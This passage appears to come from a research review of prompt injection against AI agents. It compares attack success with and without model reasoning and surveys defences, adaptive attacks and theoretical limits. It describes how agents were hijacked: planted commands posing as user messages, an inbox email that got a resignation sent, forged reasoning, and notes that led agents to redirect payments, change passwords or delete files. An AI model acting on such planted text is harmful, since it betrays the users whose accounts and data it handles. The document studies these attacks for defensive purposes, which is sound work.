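Without any check, the attack succeeded 31% of the time. A check with clean information lowered that rate, while a check that read the same hostile caption as the model choosing the actions seems to have raised it. The increases of 5 and 7 points are 10 and 14 tasks out of 200, so they could be chance. When only the check saw the hostile caption, the attack still succeeded 8% of the time, although the model choosing the actions had clean information.

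These agents are old, and the added reasoning took place outside the model. But the result resembles that of the later debate experiment by Hu and colleagues, in which the models checking one another had all read the same misleading sentence.

### Switching thinking on and off

Several 2026 studies compare the same model with and without thinking. The most careful of them, *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026), uses AgentDojo's four kinds of task: office work, banking, travel and messaging. The researchers replayed each run up to the step where the agent first read an injected command, written to look like a message from the user, then let the agent continue from that point several times.

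| Model and tasks | Attack success without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, all four kinds | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-14B, banking | 94% | 69% |
| SmolLM3-3B, banking and messaging | 13% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, banking and messaging | 62% | 80% |
| Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-8B, banking | 6% | 51% |

Thinking made the two Qwen models safer but made Gemini and Nemotron much easier to fool. With thinking off, attacks on Nemotron succeeded 6% of the time, perhaps partly because a small model struggles to carry out the attacker's request without thinking. This is less likely to explain Gemini's result, because Gemini already obeyed most of the commands with thinking off and partial compliance counted as success.

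The reasoning did affect the outcome. Without thinking, the starting point accounted for 91% of the variation in Qwen3-8B's outcomes, so most starting points almost always led to success or almost always led to failure. With thinking, the starting point accounted for 62%, and the same one led to different outcomes more often.

In two of the runs that Jia and colleagues describe, the agent reasoned and still failed. In one, it mistook the planted command for a note from the user. Its reasoning didn't correct this misattribution, and after wavering, it redirected a payment to the attacker's account. In the other, the agent wrote about finding last month's bill and had not mentioned the planted request by halfway through its reasoning. It then changed the account's password, as the attacker wanted.

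Variation between runs makes small effects hard to measure. With thinking on, two runs from the same starting point agreed in only 65 to 94% of cases, depending on the model and tasks. Thinking lowered Qwen3-8B's rate on the travel tasks by 4.6 points, but running each case only once would have shown the opposite effect 14% of the time.

*Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) reports different results for another Alibaba model, Qwen-Flash. Thinking raised the success rate of plain injected commands in all four kinds of task, including from 33% to 66% in banking. The paper suggests that thinking made the model better at carrying out the attacker's goal but not at detecting the attack.

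The effect of extended thinking can differ even between tests of the same model. HackerNoon reports that on one benchmark Claude Opus 4.6 was more susceptible with extended thinking (21.7%) than without it (14.8%). *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a web page that reproduces figures from Anthropic's system cards, reports that the model was less susceptible with thinking (17.8%) than without it (20.0%) when operating a computer.

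Reasoning doesn't reliably help models detect attacks either. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) tested models from several companies only on classifying prompts as attacks or harmless, and every one did worse with reasoning turned on. But the models had small reasoning budgets, so longer reasoning might have given a different result.

### Whether the kind of attack explains the conflict

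Reasoning may help against some kinds of attack and not others, which could explain why these results seem to conflict. The table sorts the comparisons by kind of attack.

| Kind of attack | Source | Comparison | Effect of more reasoning on attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt command | Zaremba and colleagues | o1 models reading a hostile page | Fell to zero in most settings |
| Overt command | Wu, Xiang and colleagues | QwQ-32B, told to ignore commands in data | Fell from about 65% to 25% |
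| Overt command | Jia and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, banking | Fell from 60% to 38% |
| Overt command | Jia and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash, banking | Rose from 44% to 66% |
| Overt command | *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* | Qwen-Flash, banking | Rose from 33% to 66% |
| Forged conversation structure | *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* | Qwen-Flash, four kinds of task | Rose in three, fell in one |
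| Forged reasoning | – | No comparison within one model | Unknown |
| Misleading evidence | *Get RICH or Die Scaling* | Claude using corrupted image descriptions | No improvement |
| Misleading evidence | Hu and colleagues | Reasoning models and similar ordinary ones, medical questions | Higher in all five pairs |
| Dark patterns | Cuvin and colleagues | o3 at low and high effort | Rose from 67% to 70% |

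The kind of attack can't fully explain whether thinking helps, because thinking increased resistance to overt commands in some tests and reduced it in others. Jia and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B and Gemini the same command at the same 117 points in the banking tasks, and thinking made one model more resistant and the other less.

How much thinking helped Qwen3-8B depended on how the command was worded. On the banking tasks, thinking lowered the attack's success rate by 22 points when the command was disguised as a message from the user, but by 7 points for each of two other styles, including an order to ignore all earlier instructions. Jia and colleagues suggest that a model has more to weigh when two requests both look legitimate, although they haven't tested this directly. If they are right, reasoning does sometimes help a model work out who a request came from.

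An explicit rule about which text to ignore may also matter. Zaremba, Wu, Xiang and their colleagues found clear gains from longer reasoning in tests where the prompt included one. Nobody has checked whether adding such a rule would reverse the effect of thinking on Gemini.

*I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) found that forged reasoning, text that imitates a reasoning model's own thoughts, succeeded up to 50% of the time, while attacks with the same goal written in a user's voice never succeeded. This fits role confusion, but the paper didn't test the same models with thinking off, so it doesn't show whether thinking makes them more vulnerable.

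If the weakness is a limit of reasoning, more reasoning should help most against misleading evidence and dark patterns, but none of these comparisons found a clear benefit. The evidence is weak because Claude had no uncorrupted description to work from, the models in the medical pairs differed in other training, and more capable agents get further into a manipulative page. These results count against the idea that a model only needs to think for longer, but they don't show whether a different kind of reasoning would help.

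### Separating capability, training and reasoning

Comparisons between generations of models can't separate these causes, because developers also train newer models directly against prompt injection. Willison (2026), who writes about software and AI, thinks this training has made attacks much harder to carry out.

In the computer-use test, attacks on Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 0.43% of the time with thinking and 0.39% without, far less often than attacks on Opus 4.6. Thinking during the attack can't explain the difference between the two models, since it barely changed either model's attack success rate. The difference could come from greater capability, better training or both.

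In an older example, Wu, Shah and colleagues tested attacks on agents built on GPT-4V and GPT-4o. The attacks succeeded 67% of the time with GPT-4V and 31% with GPT-4o. Their best guess at the reason was that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on the instruction hierarchy. Across the models and settings they tested, attacks also tended to succeed more often against agents that completed more ordinary tasks.

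A newer or larger model isn't always harder to fool. In Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did no better than Sonnet 4 (13.8%), and the smaller Haiku 4.5 did slightly better than both (12.0%). The Arena found only a weak correlation between capability and resistance. Its two versions of Kimi K2 differed in training as well as in thinking, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of thinking.

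Switching thinking on and off in one model is a better comparison, but a developer may have trained the model against attacks mainly in one of the two modes. To isolate reasoning, a researcher would start from a single pretrained model and train four versions of it:

| | No training against attacks | Training against attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No training to reason | Version A | Version B |
| Training to reason | Version C | Version D |

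Comparing A with C would show the effect of reasoning alone, and comparing A with B would show the effect of training against attacks. If D, which combines the two, resisted attacks much better than those separate effects would predict together, that would mean reasoning mainly helps a model apply what it has learned about attacks.

The researcher would need to test all four versions repeatedly against the same attacks of each kind, from the same starting points, and record separately whether the agent accepted the attacker's request and whether it carried it out. If C accepted far fewer false claims and manipulative designs than A, poor reasoning would be a good explanation for those failures. If only B and D improved, the explanation would be what developers had taught their models to resist.

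## Whether the weakness can be trained away or is a limit in principle

Training has made models harder to fool, but whether it can eliminate the weakness depends on the cause. If the cause is a shortcoming of current models, better training will remove it. If the cause is the single-stream design, training alone won't be enough, though feeding text to the model in a different way might be. If the weakness affects any reader who must act on strangers' text, human assistants have it too, and so would a machine of any design.

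People who argue that prompt injection is unsolvable don't always say which of these they mean, and an argument for one can easily be mistaken for an argument for another.

### The same sentence from two authors

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay this month's bills. On a supplier's website, the agent reads that the company has changed banks and wants payments sent to a new account. The supplier might have written the notice, or a thief might have broken into the site and written it, and the page would be identical, character for character, in both cases.

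Let q be the probability that the agent pays into the new account after reading this page. As with the two identical notices that a page had moved, the agent has to treat both versions alike, so q is the same for each:

share of honest notices it follows = share of thefts that succeed = q.

An agent that falls for only 1% of such thefts will therefore ignore 99% of honest notices. Training can change q, the rate at which the agent acts on both honest and fake notices, but it can't make the agent act on honest notices more often than on fake ones. Longer reasoning, a new architecture or a human clerk couldn't do this either.

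Information from outside the page can distinguish the two versions. A clerk might phone the supplier on a number already on file, and an agent might ask the user or check the name on the account.

Some real attacks come close to this case. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) describes one in which the attacker posted an apparently ordinary problem report in a public code repository on GitHub. The user then asked an agent to investigate the report, so the agent was supposed to act on a stranger's text. A careful reader could still have noticed that fixing a bug doesn't normally require sending out private data. Most of the planted commands in the experiments on prompt injection were easier still to recognize. If the user wants a summary of a page, an agent can refuse a request on the page for a private file without knowing who wrote it.

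### A theorem about prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that, under certain assumptions, a long enough prompt can bring out bad behaviour that training has made very rare. They give every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some kind of behaviour, such as politeness. They then treat the model P as a mixture of two components:

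P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and α is the weight of the bad component before the model receives a prompt. Each sentence in the prompt changes the weights. A sentence that P₋ would be more likely to write than P₊ shifts weight towards P₋. If sentences drawn from P₋ favour it by more than β on average, on a logarithmic scale, then a prompt of

(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) ÷ β

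sentences can bring the model's average score to within ε of the highest score that P₋ ever gets, or lower.

Because of the logarithm, making a behaviour rarer gives little protection. With β = 5 and ε = 0.1, it takes 3.5 sentences to bring out a bad component with a weight of one in a million, and 4.9 sentences for one in a billion.

Wolf and colleagues tested this on the chat version of Llama 2 13B. They couldn't extract a bad component from the model, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used its sentences as the prompt. The original model began behaving badly after roughly three sentences, and a protective instruction at the start delayed this by about one sentence. They also estimated that β was one-fifth as large in the version without alignment training. From this they conjecture that alignment may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out with the right prompt.

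The theorem is often summarised, incorrectly if its assumptions are left out, as saying that a prompt can elicit any behaviour with a non-zero probability. For example, if a program ignores its input and produces a rude sentence at random one time in a million, no prompt can make rudeness more likely. The theorem doesn't apply to this program because it has no component that keeps producing rude sentences once it has started. Whether real language models contain such components is an empirical question, which Wolf and colleagues leave to future work.

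The theorem also assumes the attacker can write the whole prompt. On the web, an attacker may control only a product review, which reaches the model with a tool tag, alongside the user's request. The theorem guarantees that some prompt works, but not that a prompt restricted in this way does. A model that used role tags reliably would have no reason to change its behaviour because a review was rude.

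Another assumption is that a sentence's score depends only on the sentence. This is reasonable for insults but not for payments. "Pay the new account" is harmless or disastrous depending on who owns the account, which can't be determined from the sentence alone.

Finally, the theorem concerns a model that isn't retrained and has no outside safeguards. Wolf and colleagues take their result as a reason to develop methods that control a model while it runs. The theorem somewhat supports the weaker reading of claim 5, that some attack will always get through. It doesn't show that web agents will always be easy to fool, or that finding a successful attack will continue to take little effort.

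### The missing boundary

David C, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues from the design of language models. The argument has three premises:

1. A model only predicts the next token, so it has no built-in distinction between instructions and data.
2. The measures that stop similar attacks on databases work by enforcing that distinction.
3. Detecting attacks, training models to ignore them and marking text as data all try to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it.

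David C concludes that prompt injection may never be preventable the way database attacks are. In security, a "confused deputy" is a program that someone tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Programmers can usually fix such a program, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable".

The lack of a built-in distinction between instructions and data does not mean that models can't learn a reliable one. Next-token prediction has no built-in distinction between French and English either, yet models learn to keep the two apart very well. Research on role confusion shows that models do partly learn to separate instructions from data.

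The present design lacks the guarantee that a database can offer, which matters in security because attackers look for the exceptions. The argument therefore supports a limit on how certain anyone can be about a model of this design, but it doesn't establish how often such a model must fail.

David C recommends using ordinary software outside the model to limit what the system can do. One rule, suggested in an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent that had just read a stranger's email would lose access to the user's bank account. The rule would work even if the email fooled the model completely. It would also stop the agent from paying a supplier whose bank details had really changed, unless the user stepped in.

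### OpenAI's comparison with scams

According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), prompt injection, much like scams and social engineering, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" because attackers will keep adapting.

The comparison with scams suggests that any reader can be fooled, since scams work on people too. But this is a forecast based on an analogy, and it is little help in estimating how often agents will fail. OpenAI's stated goal is for users to trust an agent as they would a very competent colleague who knows about security, a standard that might still allow occasional mistakes.

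OpenAI also describes training new versions of its agent on attacks found by an automated attacker, which it built with reinforcement learning. The attacker writes an injection, tests it in a simulator, and revises it based on how the agent would respond. One of its attacks was an email planted in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI has already released a version trained on such attacks to all Atlas users.

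OpenAI's automated attacker can read the agent's private reasoning and outsiders can't, so OpenAI may find many attacks first. OpenAI expects its attacker to improve as language models do, but outsiders' attackers should improve too, so better models won't necessarily favour the defence.

By July 2026, OpenAI's latest models had improved so much that common robustness tests could no longer measure further progress, according to its paper *GPT-Red* (2026). OpenAI responded by training a stronger automated attacker, also called GPT-Red, to find weaknesses before wider release. This is evidence that training works against known attacks, but not that OpenAI considers the problem solved.

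### When the attacker knows the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues argue that those earlier tests were too easy because they used fixed lists of attacks or automated methods that were not adapted to the defence.

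They instead let the attack adapt. A program proposed an attack, measured how well the attack worked, and used the result to write the next one. The table shows five of the defences against prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
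| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to screen for attacks | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Attacks from a fixed set had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two defences that change the prompt, and 2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign. Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants. Together, the participants succeeded in every one of a selected set of cases, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them.

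Many successful attacks looked harmless. One presented deleting a file as a routine step that company policy required after a calendar change. A filter can't block such notes without also blocking real ones, which is a milder form of the bank-notice problem. But a filter reads the note out of context, and an agent that knew the user's request might see that the request had nothing to do with deleting files.

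These results show that stopping fixed attacks is weak evidence that a defence will stop a determined attacker, but they don't show that every possible defence will fail. The attackers had plenty of computing power and sometimes received detailed feedback, such as a filter's confidence score. Nasr and colleagues set out to test whether an attacker could break each defence, not what resources that would take. They also point out that image classifiers became meaningfully more robust when developers generated new attacks throughout training, although only against those kinds of attack. OpenAI's training method for Atlas follows the same principle.

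Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) note in *PIArena* that many defences looked effective at first but did much worse on more varied attacks. *SecPO* (2026) describes a newer form of training against attacks. In one of its examples, hidden text asked a medical agent for a wrong but plausible diagnosis. The model trained with SecPO gave the correct diagnosis, while Meta-SecAlign followed the hidden request. The example shows that better training can fix a particular failure, but not how often it does so.

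### More attacks but a weaker defence

Training on more attacks doesn't always help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes a study in which researchers used two automated tools to attack the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. The tool PISmith found 7,132 successful attacks, and RL-Hammer found 4,282.

The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with three new attacks. Against the most effective attack, the copy trained on the larger collection failed on 19 of 40 tasks (47.5%) and the other copy failed on 11 (27.5%). The larger collection also gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups they tried.

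The comparison is between two trained copies of the model, and it doesn't show that training made the model easier to hijack. Simple attacks had already succeeded against the untrained model on all 40 tasks, which the researchers chose for that reason. The evidence for a difference between the two copies is also thin. If they were equally vulnerable, a gap of at least eight tasks would occur by chance about one time in ten. If the larger collection were equally likely to do better or worse in each set-up, it would do worse in at least three of the four set-ups 31% of the time.

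The researchers attribute this to the tools repeatedly rewording a few tricks, such as telling the agent that it had already finished the user's task. A model trained on thousands of versions of one trick may learn little about others. This is plausible, but the collections came from different tools and may have differed in more than size and variety. Training on small and large samples from a single tool's collection would separate these effects.

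The same researchers then built PIPETTE, which rewards the attacking tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Across three models, adaptive attackers with around 250 attempts succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 tasks. With so few tasks, a result of 10% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 24%. Still, training removed most of the models' failures on tasks chosen for being vulnerable, without changing their single-stream design.

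### Encoding instructions and data differently

If the single stream causes the weakness, changing the stream should reduce it. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) tested this on six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

A language model starts by converting each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Ordinarily, a word has the same embedding whether it comes from the user or from a web page, and the model has to work out its role from the surrounding text. ASIDE changes the embeddings of all data tokens. It takes the numbers in pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that

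(x₁, x₂) becomes (−x₂, x₁).

The software that assembles the prompt labels the tokens that are data, so an attacker can't change the label by writing text on the page. The model learns what the two kinds of embedding mean from about 52,000 ordinary examples of instructions and data, none of which are attacks.

Zverev and colleagues compared ASIDE with ordinary models that had the same training and markers around the data. They also tested an earlier design, ISE, which adds a learned list of numbers to each data embedding instead of rotating it. The table shows the average success rate of indirect prompt injections across the six models, calculated from the published figures.

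| Test | Ordinary model | ISE | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands hidden in text | 15% | 12% | 5% |
| Commands hidden in code | 15% | 15% | 9% |
| Commands after the data | 46% | 46% | 28% |
| Commands before and after the data | 45% | 51% | 36% |

The averages combine very different results from individual models. In the last test, almost all of ASIDE's improvement came from Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B. Llama 2 7B did slightly worse with ASIDE (50%) than without it (45%).

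A further experiment by Zverev and colleagues gives better evidence of cause. They took models already trained with ASIDE and gave the planted command the embeddings of an instruction instead of those of data. The models obeyed almost twice as often, even though the words stayed the same. The role confusion experiment by Ye and colleagues changed the words around the command, which could have affected the model in other ways.

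ISE's failure suggests that labelling the data at the start isn't enough. A probe could perfectly separate instructions from data in the first layer of both ISE and ASIDE. In later layers, the separation faded to about the level of an ordinary model in ISE but stayed stronger throughout in ASIDE.

The single-stream explanation therefore seems partly right. Encoding data differently makes models more resistant to attacks, even without training against them. But attacks still succeeded about a third of the time in the last two tests, so a model can have a reliable label for every token and still fail to act on it. More training might teach it to, but the results here don't show how much ASIDE and training against attacks would help in combination.

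ASIDE's results also come from fixed attacks on single exchanges. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks might succeed much more often, and a web agent has to keep track of sources over many steps. Even a perfect label would not determine what the agent should do with the data. In the bank example, the notice is correctly identified as coming from a web page, but the agent still has to work out whether it is true.

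### What a low attack rate can show

Recent models from the leading developers fail far less often than older ones on the same tests. To see what this implies about a limit, it helps to separate attacks that look exactly like honest requests from all the others. Let u be the share of attacks that are indistinguishable from honest requests, q the share of those that the agent carries out, and e the share of the other attacks that succeed. Then

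attack success rate = u × q + (1 − u) × e.

Training can push e towards zero. To reduce u × q, the agent has to refuse more honest requests or check them elsewhere. If 4% of attacks are indistinguishable from honest requests (u) and the agent carries out half of those (q), its failure rate can't fall below 2%. These indistinguishable attacks could account for all of Claude Opus 5's 2.0% failure rate on the Gray Swan test or none of it, and the overall rate isn't enough to determine their share.

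A low but non-zero rate is therefore only weak evidence of a limit, because unfinished training would produce the same result. It counts against the stronger reading of claim 5, that better models are no harder to fool. If the single-stream design imposes a minimum failure rate, that minimum must be below the rates such models have already reached on those tests.

Even an attack success rate of zero depends on the attacker. Yin and colleagues trained two earlier kinds of automated attacker directly against GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra, and neither ever succeeded. Their own attacker, which was first trained on easier models, succeeded within ten attempts in 93.8% of cases against Luna and almost half against Terra.

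Changes in usefulness reveal more about the kind of limit. If a model resists more attacks only by refusing more honest requests, it may just be lowering q. Claude Sonnet 4.6 seems to have done this in the SearchGEO study, when it rejected a real assistant along with the invented add-ons. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, completed 65% of ordinary tasks after PIPETTE's training, up from 62%, so most of the failures that PIPETTE removed were probably avoidable without making the model less useful.

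No test can prove that every attack will fail, and even a low success rate can matter a great deal when many agents read the same page. If an attack works once in 10,000 visits and a million agents visit, it will work on about 100 of them. That may be tolerable for agents that compare water bottles. For agents with access to bank accounts, David C advises that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.
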